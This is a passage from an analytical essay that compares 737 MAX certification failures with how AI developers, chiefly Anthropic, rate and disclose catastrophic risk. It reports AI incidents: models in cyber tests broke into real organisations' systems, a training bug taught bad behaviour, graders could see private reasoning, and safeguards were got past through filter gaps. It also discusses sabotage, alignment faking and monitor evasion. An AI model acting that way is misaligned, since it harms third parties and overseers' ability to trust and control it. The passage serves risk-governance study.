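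### How severity sets the evidence

Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and each class has a limit on the average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew or a smaller safety margin, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
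| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

European guidance explains where the last figure came from. Serious accidents had historically happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

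10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts, and add backups where one part isn't reliable enough. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). For a major failure, by contrast, a manufacturer can often rely on experience with similar systems.

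Reclassifying a failure from "catastrophic" to "hazardous" allows it to happen a hundred times as often, and may mean the manufacturer doesn't need a second sensor. The classification depends heavily on what engineers expect the pilots to do.

### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in tight turns and near a stall, when the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the MAX handle like the earlier planes. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

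The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The FAA knew before it certified the MAX that such sensors were fragile. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

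Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

### The assumption about pilots

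Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in unusual manoeuvres, such as tight turns at high speed. For both ratings, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a failure they already trained for, and correct it within about four seconds.

The FAA's guidance allows pilots one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no studies to support these figures. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) also points out that the guidance was written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming.

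Boeing had evidence that its four-second assumption was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its pilots reacted to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether to raise the classification from hazardous to catastrophic, since some pilots might not react quickly enough, but Boeing left it unchanged. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mention the slow reaction, but Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

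A simple calculation shows how much depended on this assumption. Suppose an unwanted activation happens once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, and one crew in a hundred then loses control:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷

That is one catastrophe in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. Two test pilots are far too few to measure the failure rate, but if one of them reacts too slowly, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is hard to believe.

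For the unusual manoeuvres, Boeing used another favourable assumption. It multiplied the failure rate by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this approach non-standard and thought the FAA had intended the one-in-a-thousand figure only for choosing flight tests.

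### More authority, same analysis

At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it took just over two seconds to move 0.6 degrees, the old limit, and more than nine to move 2.5 degrees, the new one. Boeing assumed that the pilot would react in four seconds. That assumption became much more important under the new limit, because a single activation no longer finished before then, and the stabiliser kept moving for another five seconds if the pilot was slow.

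Boeing did not update its safety assessment when revision D of the software's requirements added the low-speed function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after revision C, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's engineers saw no need to repeat the analysis because they regarded high speed as the critical case. They also thought repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each before the next.

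Boeing's analysis of sensor faults had a similar gap. It covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Nobody analysed the more likely fault, a single false reading. Boeing already rated the double fault catastrophic, so adding MCAS didn't seem to change anything.

In December 2015, one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Attendees at a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

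The Joint Authorities Technical Review had the impression that Boeing's hazard assessments served "to document the design as already defined" and did not influence it. This is close to decay into paperwork, although the severity class still mattered, because a catastrophic rating would have forced Boeing to change the design. But the analysis that should have determined the class no longer matched the aircraft.

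### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, so the arrangement was roughly the reverse of placing outside evaluators inside an AI developer. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers.

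By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had initially kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated approval of the first that December. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the second because of errors and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

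In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work, and more than 520 took part. Of the FAA's representatives who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. The respondents cited heavy workloads, schedules and confusion between their two roles, so not all of the pressure came from managers demanding a signature. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% understood how to report such pressure.

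At least four of these representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of the documents that mentioned the ten-second reaction. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, staff also had to try to resolve problems internally before involving the FAA's experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer, though it did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities use it.

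### A calculation between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that wrongly showed that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations without a correction, the control column became "too heavy" to move.

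Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. Officials had deleted the draft's only mention of MCAS, and later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews. On 3 December, FAA analysts predicted that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal accidents and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

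If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, 15 accidents amount to one in roughly 30 to 40 million flight hours, or about 25 to 35 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

Its officials gave several reasons. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson said the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. He also told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash, though he later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS. A spokesman says in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they use the most conservative approach. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, told the committee, "Pilots are part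 of the system".

The 15 predicted crashes were also spread over several decades, so the risk over a few months was less alarming. With about 400 aircraft in service for the seven months until July, the FAA's assumptions imply only about a 2% chance of another crash. Someone who trusted that figure might reasonably have waited for the fix. But it depended on the assumption that only one crew in a hundred would fail. All else equal, the chance of a crash rises quickly with the share of crews who fail.

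| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Chance of another crash by July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 2 | 63% |

One of the two Lion Air crews had already failed. The directive should have improved later crews' chances, so a failure rate of 1 in 2 was probably too pessimistic. But the FAA had little evidence for 1 in 100, so its analysis was less conservative than the spokesman suggested.

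The estimate also seems to have had little influence. Dickson wrote that the FAA had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive in November, before the analysts had finished. A review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee who else had known about it. Nobody appears to have said what level of risk would have grounded the aircraft. This is strong evidence of decay but not proof, because the board might have objected to a much higher estimate.

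On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Other countries grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report, while US and French investigators objected that the report did not adequately cover the crew's performance.

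### Compliance without safety

In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not analysed a false reading from a single sensor and had not repeated its failure analysis after changing MCAS. Boeing still found "no process violation or non-compliance". An unfinished FAA review reached the same conclusion two months later. Boeing also told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of MCAS's wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests.

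The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA set up, found many of the same gaps and concluded that compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

If Boeing and the FAA were right that the MAX complied, the standard had a serious weakness, because it let a manufacturer meet a limit of 1 in 10 million with an untested assumption about pilots and keep that result after changing the system. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with software that compared readings from both sensors and activated only once each time the nose rose too high.

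### The door plug and Boeing's safety culture

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and its delegated certification work. In February 2024, the expert panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised how it managed the employees who acted for the FAA, which made retaliation against them harder, but the panel thought it could still happen. Some employees also doubted that they could report concerns without being punished.

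A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX operated by Alaska Airlines, minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an unused emergency exit. None of the 177 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had removed the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and that it was reinstalled without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025, the board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in Boeing's records of removed parts.

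Calculating the strength of the bolts would not have revealed this risk, because the calculation would have assumed that the bolts were there. More paperwork would have helped, because a record of the plug's removal would have prompted an inspection. Boeing's rules required that record, but nobody made it.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's representatives at the company to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

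### Falling accident rates

Flying became much safer while regulators used these numerical limits. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, which includes both MAX crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits certification with a major role in the industry's "exemplary safety record".

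The limits explain only part of the improvement in safety, since engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation also improved. But aviation's safety record is evidence that a required risk number doesn't inevitably become useless paperwork. A limit of 1 in a billion gives engineers a strong reason to install a second sensor, provided they acknowledge that the failure could be catastrophic.

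The limits probably work best for parts whose failure rates engineers can measure over millions of flights. For MCAS, the most important input was how a surprised crew would behave, and Boeing had hardly any data on it. An AI developer that estimates how often criminals will try to misuse its model, and how often they will succeed, has the same problem.

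## How AI developers state their risks today

Most AI developers publish capability thresholds, and some rate the remaining risk in words. Developers hardly ever publish a probability of harm. They also have no numerical limit on catastrophic failures, whereas aircraft manufacturers must stay below one.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or revised a safety framework in 2025. OpenAI's framework set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the definition didn't include a probability. Google DeepMind defined several of its "critical capability levels" by whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", also without giving a probability. Meta rated a model's risk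 as moderate, high or critical by how much it would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

| Developer | Main way of stating risk | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Verbal ratings and capability thresholds | For novel weapons only |
| OpenAI (2025) | Capability thresholds | None |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Capability thresholds | None |
| Meta (2025) | Verbal ratings based on capability | None |
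| xAI (2025) | Limits on test results | None |

xAI relied most on numbers. Its framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Engineers can measure both figures, but neither is a probability of harm. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. How much harm follows depends on who is asking and what they can do with it.

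None of these five companies has tied its risk words to ranges of probability. Most of what is known about how such words work in practice comes from Anthropic, because it discloses the most. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic has therefore publicly admitted more mistakes than its competitors, but this doesn't show that it makes more, since a company that never checked whether its filters were running would have no gap to report.

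### Why Anthropic gave up fixed commitments

Under the first two versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards for that model's abilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a public list of safety goals, and periodic risk reports. The company still lists the safeguards it plans to have at each capability threshold, but it no longer promises to meet the stricter standard it recommends for the industry.

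Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the change responds to a collective action problem. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, because nobody yet knew which tests or safeguards those models would need.

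Routine deadlines can lower the quality of risk work. Anthropic's old policy originally required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months because the deadline had led teams to test often but less thoroughly. The company now has to produce a full risk report every three to six months.

Critics object that a commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it. Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will always find reasons why it doesn't. He now expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. If he is right, executives decide by their own judgement and the written threshold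 has little effect.

The promises that remain are also hard to trigger. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a good case for safety, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race between secretive companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

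Anthropic's best defence is that the old promise distorted its risk estimates, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold had such serious consequences. When a report triggers nothing automatically, its writers have less reason to bias the result, but the company also doesn't have to act on a bad one.

### Four ratings in seven months

Announcing version 3 on its website, Anthropic (2026) said the new reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first report, published the same month, gave its overall ratings in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated both sabotage by misaligned models and the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table of ratings, it described all four risks as "low". These descriptions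 are consistent in ordinary English, where a very low risk is also low, but they would contradict each other if "low" and "very low" referred to separate ranges.

In an outside review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

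Anthropic stated the risk from misaligned models four times between February and August.

| 2026 | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | First risk report | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Risk update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | System card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Second risk report | Low |

On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card, the technical document that a developer publishes with a new model. The summary had described the risk as "low", while the main text called it "very low". Seven weeks later, the company deliberately changed its rating from "very low" to "low", and the press reported the change. If "low" meant ten times the risk of "very low", the June error was like printing 1% instead of 0.1%.

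### A higher rating than the argument supported

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The report runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its argument about misalignment has the form of a calculation. It divides the problem into misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

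expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented

But Anthropic fills in the formula with words. It says that widespread, severe misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 1 to 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60 to 80%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail is between 0.2% (0.01 × 0.2) and 2% (0.05 × 0.4). The vagueness of these two phrases creates a tenfold range, which doesn't yet account for how likely the model is to attempt anything catastrophic.

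Mowshowitz rejects the second phrase because a model that is misaligned in most situations without anyone noticing has already got past the company's tests, and should be expected to get past the other safeguards more easily too. Assuming otherwise is like treating a filter and a monitor as independent when one trick can fool both. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that current models can't do much covertly, such as reasoning without leaving a trace that people can read. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

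Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose the higher rating to allow for greater uncertainty.

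Rating the risk higher than the argument implied was reasonable, because the incidents suggested that Anthropic knew less about its own tests than it had thought. But it means the conclusion came from a judgement that overrode the report's long chain of claims, and readers can't examine that judgement the way they can examine the claims.

Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the lowest rating the evidence supports and leans towards "medium". He points out that Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a model sabotaged by an insider, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so Anthropic could have rated the total "very low" only by leaving this part out. The inconsistency would have been obvious if Anthropic had put a number on each part.

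Senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of the decision to raise the rating, which was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to Mythos 5's review of the draft, as described by The Next Web. Anthropic had given the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The dispute is some evidence that the rating mattered to those involved, since people rarely argue about a form that nobody uses. But they may have cared mainly about how the rating would look after a run of embarrassing incidents, which would be closer to Michael Power's secondary risk management. The public account doesn't give their reasons.

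### Eleven months without the filters

The February rating for known kinds of weapons depended heavily on filters that had been off for part of Anthropic's traffic since May 2025. This traffic came from people the company pays, mostly through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. They produced about 133 million exchanges before Anthropic turned the filters on for this traffic in April 2026.

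The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers notice that anything was missing. Many of the vendors did not screen their workers well enough to keep out even the less capable attackers the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

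The February report missed the gap because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", in Anthropic's words, quoted by The Next Web. The report assessed how well the filters resisted attempts to get around them, but not whether some traffic never reached them. Boeing's engineers similarly analysed a combination of two sensor faults but left out the case of a single false reading. A list of every route by which a person could reach a model might have helped in February, whereas better measurements of the filters would not have.

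Anthropic then searched for misuse by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were meant to seek harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found a handful with possible harmful uses but no clearly worrying case. Serious harm from the gap is therefore unlikely, though the search could have missed something.

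Even so, the company raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from the published "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery had made it think other, similar problems were more likely. This reasoning is sound, because a gap that goes unnoticed for eleven months is evidence about how well a company checks its safeguards, whether or not anyone exploited it. Boeing, by contrast, reviewed its work after the first 737 MAX crash and reported that it had broken no rule.

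An outside tip in April revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic didn't need a risk rating to act on this specific fault, and it cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

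### Two reworded thresholds

Anthropic also changed two capability thresholds between the reports. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop them. Since May 2026, it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project needs, meaning that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

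Anthropic said the new wording fits the danger better. That is plausible, since a shortage of experts may well be the main obstacle for most such projects. But in February the company had judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced groups develop novel weapons. By August it thought its models might help these groups significantly. The models did not meet the new threshold, but they might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz considers models substituting for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all the other ways a model might help.

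The other threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic tests for this partly with problems from its own past work. Its most capable internal model, called Model 2, solved 62.8% of them, and the company thinks a full replacement would score about 85%.

The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if the computing power and efficiency behind the best models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

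In April, Anthropic ruled out a reading under which doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to cross the threshold. In July, it also ruled out cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. For example, if progress would have slowed to threefold a year without the tools but stays at ninefold with them, AI has doubled the speed of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. The threshold has still not been crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic drew this distinction because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

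All three changes either made a threshold harder to reach or ruled out a reading that would have made it easier to reach. Anthropic made them as its models were getting closer to the thresholds. By August, AI was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had similarly narrowed the security standard for its stronger safeguards in May 2025, the month it first deployed models under them. The narrower standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

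Each of these changes could have been made in good faith, since people often discover what a definition leaves out only when they apply it. Anthropic admits that the research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and it publishes a list of every change with its reasons. But the changes resemble NASA's treatment of cracked turbine blades, where each new limit also had an engineering argument. If the company reworded a threshold to make it stricter, that would be good evidence that it is responding to the danger rather than adjusting its definitions to suit its own models.

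The effect on safeguards was smaller than the wording suggests. Crossing the novel-weapons threshold would mainly have committed Anthropic to applying its existing protections to a wider range of biological and chemical questions. It had already added safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks when it released Fable 5 to the public. The automated-research threshold matters more, because if a model crossed it, the company would have to log and analyse all its critical development work and have an outside expert review its risk reports.

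### Which decisions the ratings changed

The tenfold test for decay is hard to apply to the February ratings. They supported a general conclusion that Anthropic's work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", and ratings ten times lower would presumably have supported the same conclusion. The effect of ratings ten times higher is less clear, because the policy sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. Instead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response.

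If Anthropic judged the industry's risk to be high and justified going ahead largely by marginal risk, it would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A very bad rating would therefore change who makes the decision and might change the outcome.

The timing of the reports also limits their influence. Anthropic doesn't tie them to launches, and it had already released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it raised its misalignment rating in August. It does analyse a model's risks at release if the model is significantly more capable than those it has covered before. An estimate made then is more likely to affect the release than one in a report that looks back over several months.

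Anthropic's choice to keep Model 2 for internal use is the strongest candidate for a decision based on risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release the model but was not broadly slowing development. The reason is unclear. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors catch up. Keeping it internal would also be an odd response to the misalignment rating, since Anthropic argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through use by customers.

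Anthropic's introduction of Model 2 to its own staff is better evidence, because a judgement about risk affected who could use the model and when. Anthropic held a review first, then allowed only limited use in places with stronger controls. But the judgement came from a short discussion among senior staff, who had to rely mostly on tests of earlier versions, rather than from the rating published months later.

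Specific faults have changed decisions more visibly. While training the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a bug had taught the model to imitate bad behaviour that it was only supposed to report. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted the training from an earlier point. After the cybersecurity incidents, the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three break-ins. In August it found that the search had missed some transcripts, including one that showed a fourth break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

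The August report also disclosed failures that nobody outside the company would have discovered. When Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, the process that graded answers could see the model's private reasoning in about 5% of cases. If a model learns to produce reasoning that earns high grades, it becomes harder to monitor. Anthropic had also accidentally trained several models on stories about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims. It had misconfigured the filters meant to remove these stories, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

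A company that wanted only a reassuring document would have left these disclosures out. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports, but the disclosures changed his mind. They are the best evidence that the process behind the reports has not decayed into paperwork. They show that Anthropic investigates its faults, but not that it bases decisions on its ratings.

The review by Mythos 5 gives some reason for caution. It called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident when it could have summarized it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail, but it published the report without doing so. Anthropic apparently put the deadline ahead of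 correcting a known weakness, which is a likely way for risk quantification to start decaying into paperwork.

The policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. By design, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which makes it a clear example of what Power describes, outsiders checking the process.

On this evidence, the verbal ratings nearly fail the test. They have no defined ranges, and there is no public record of a launch, safeguard or budget that depended on one. The thresholds do better because crossing one still obliges the company to act, but that obligation also gives the company a reason to keep rewording them. Executives may have a private limit. If so, Anthropic could show that it uses its ratings by publishing what it would do differently at "medium". It has avoided this even for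 narrower risks, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code, for which it wrote that it would invest in further protection "if required". Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic should say when further protection would be required.

### The prospectus and personal estimates

Anthropic had filed its investor prospectus with the US securities regulator by late October 2026, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Its warnings to investors included the possibility that models will develop too fast for adequate safety measures. People at the company have described the dangers of AI in much stronger terms elsewhere. One of its senior researchers has publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly.

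Anthropic's risk reports and the personal estimates cover different risks, so the gap between them does not show that the company tells the public "low" and believes something else. The reports cover Anthropic's own models as they are now, including the chance that those models corrupt their successors. The personal estimates cover every developer and all the more capable systems that may follow, over a period that the speakers often leave open. German banks, by contrast, seem to have sent regulators one estimate of default risk and set their interest rates by another, even though both estimates were of the same borrower's chance of default within the same year.

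Someone can honestly call today's risk low and still expect a high risk over the next decade. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% this year and grows by half every year. The total chance over ten years is then about 11%, and more than half of that comes from the last two years.

A prospectus lists things that might go wrong, without probabilities. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out, so lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely dangers. A warning that something could happen is consistent with a rating of "low" but doesn't support it.

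The personal estimates could still conflict with the ratings. If "low" means a 0.1% chance over the next year, the annual risk has to grow quickly for the total to reach 10% within a decade. If it means 1%, the annual risk barely has to grow, since ten years at 1% already come to almost 10%. A 1% annual risk would be alarming for a product that is already on sale, but Anthropic doesn't define "low", so the rating doesn't rule it out.

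## What laws and outside reviewers ask for

The fourth premise in the case for decay is that outsiders reward the document. If that is true, it should show in what lawmakers, graders and reviewers ask developers to produce.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't give a numerical probability.

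New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish a framework and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such rule in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties requires developers to state a probability of harm, so although incident reports record what went wrong, regulators may have no forecast to compare them with.

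A developer can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. It must then give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each of its most capable models. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, and to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. In principle, this ties the estimate to a decision, but the developer writes its own definition of "acceptable" and can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". The AI Act does let the European Commission test a model itself, so officials don't have to rely on the developer's documents.

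California's fines may encourage vague writing. A company can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can avoid the risk of breaking a promise to test every model before release by writing instead that it "may consider" testing. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is under 0.2% of revenue. A fine that small gives a company little reason to be vague, and even less reason to keep a promise that is expensive to carry out.

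### Separate documents for the regulator

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, in addition to its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In its February 2026 risk report, the company says it meets statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. It therefore writes one set of documents required by law and another required by its own policy.

This split may protect candour. Lawyers can keep the compliance documents narrow and legally safe, which leaves the safety team freer to write about uncertainty and mistakes elsewhere. Anthropic's August report, which disclosed that filters had been off for eleven months, might not have been published if every admission could have led to a fine. The protection is only partial, since SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them.

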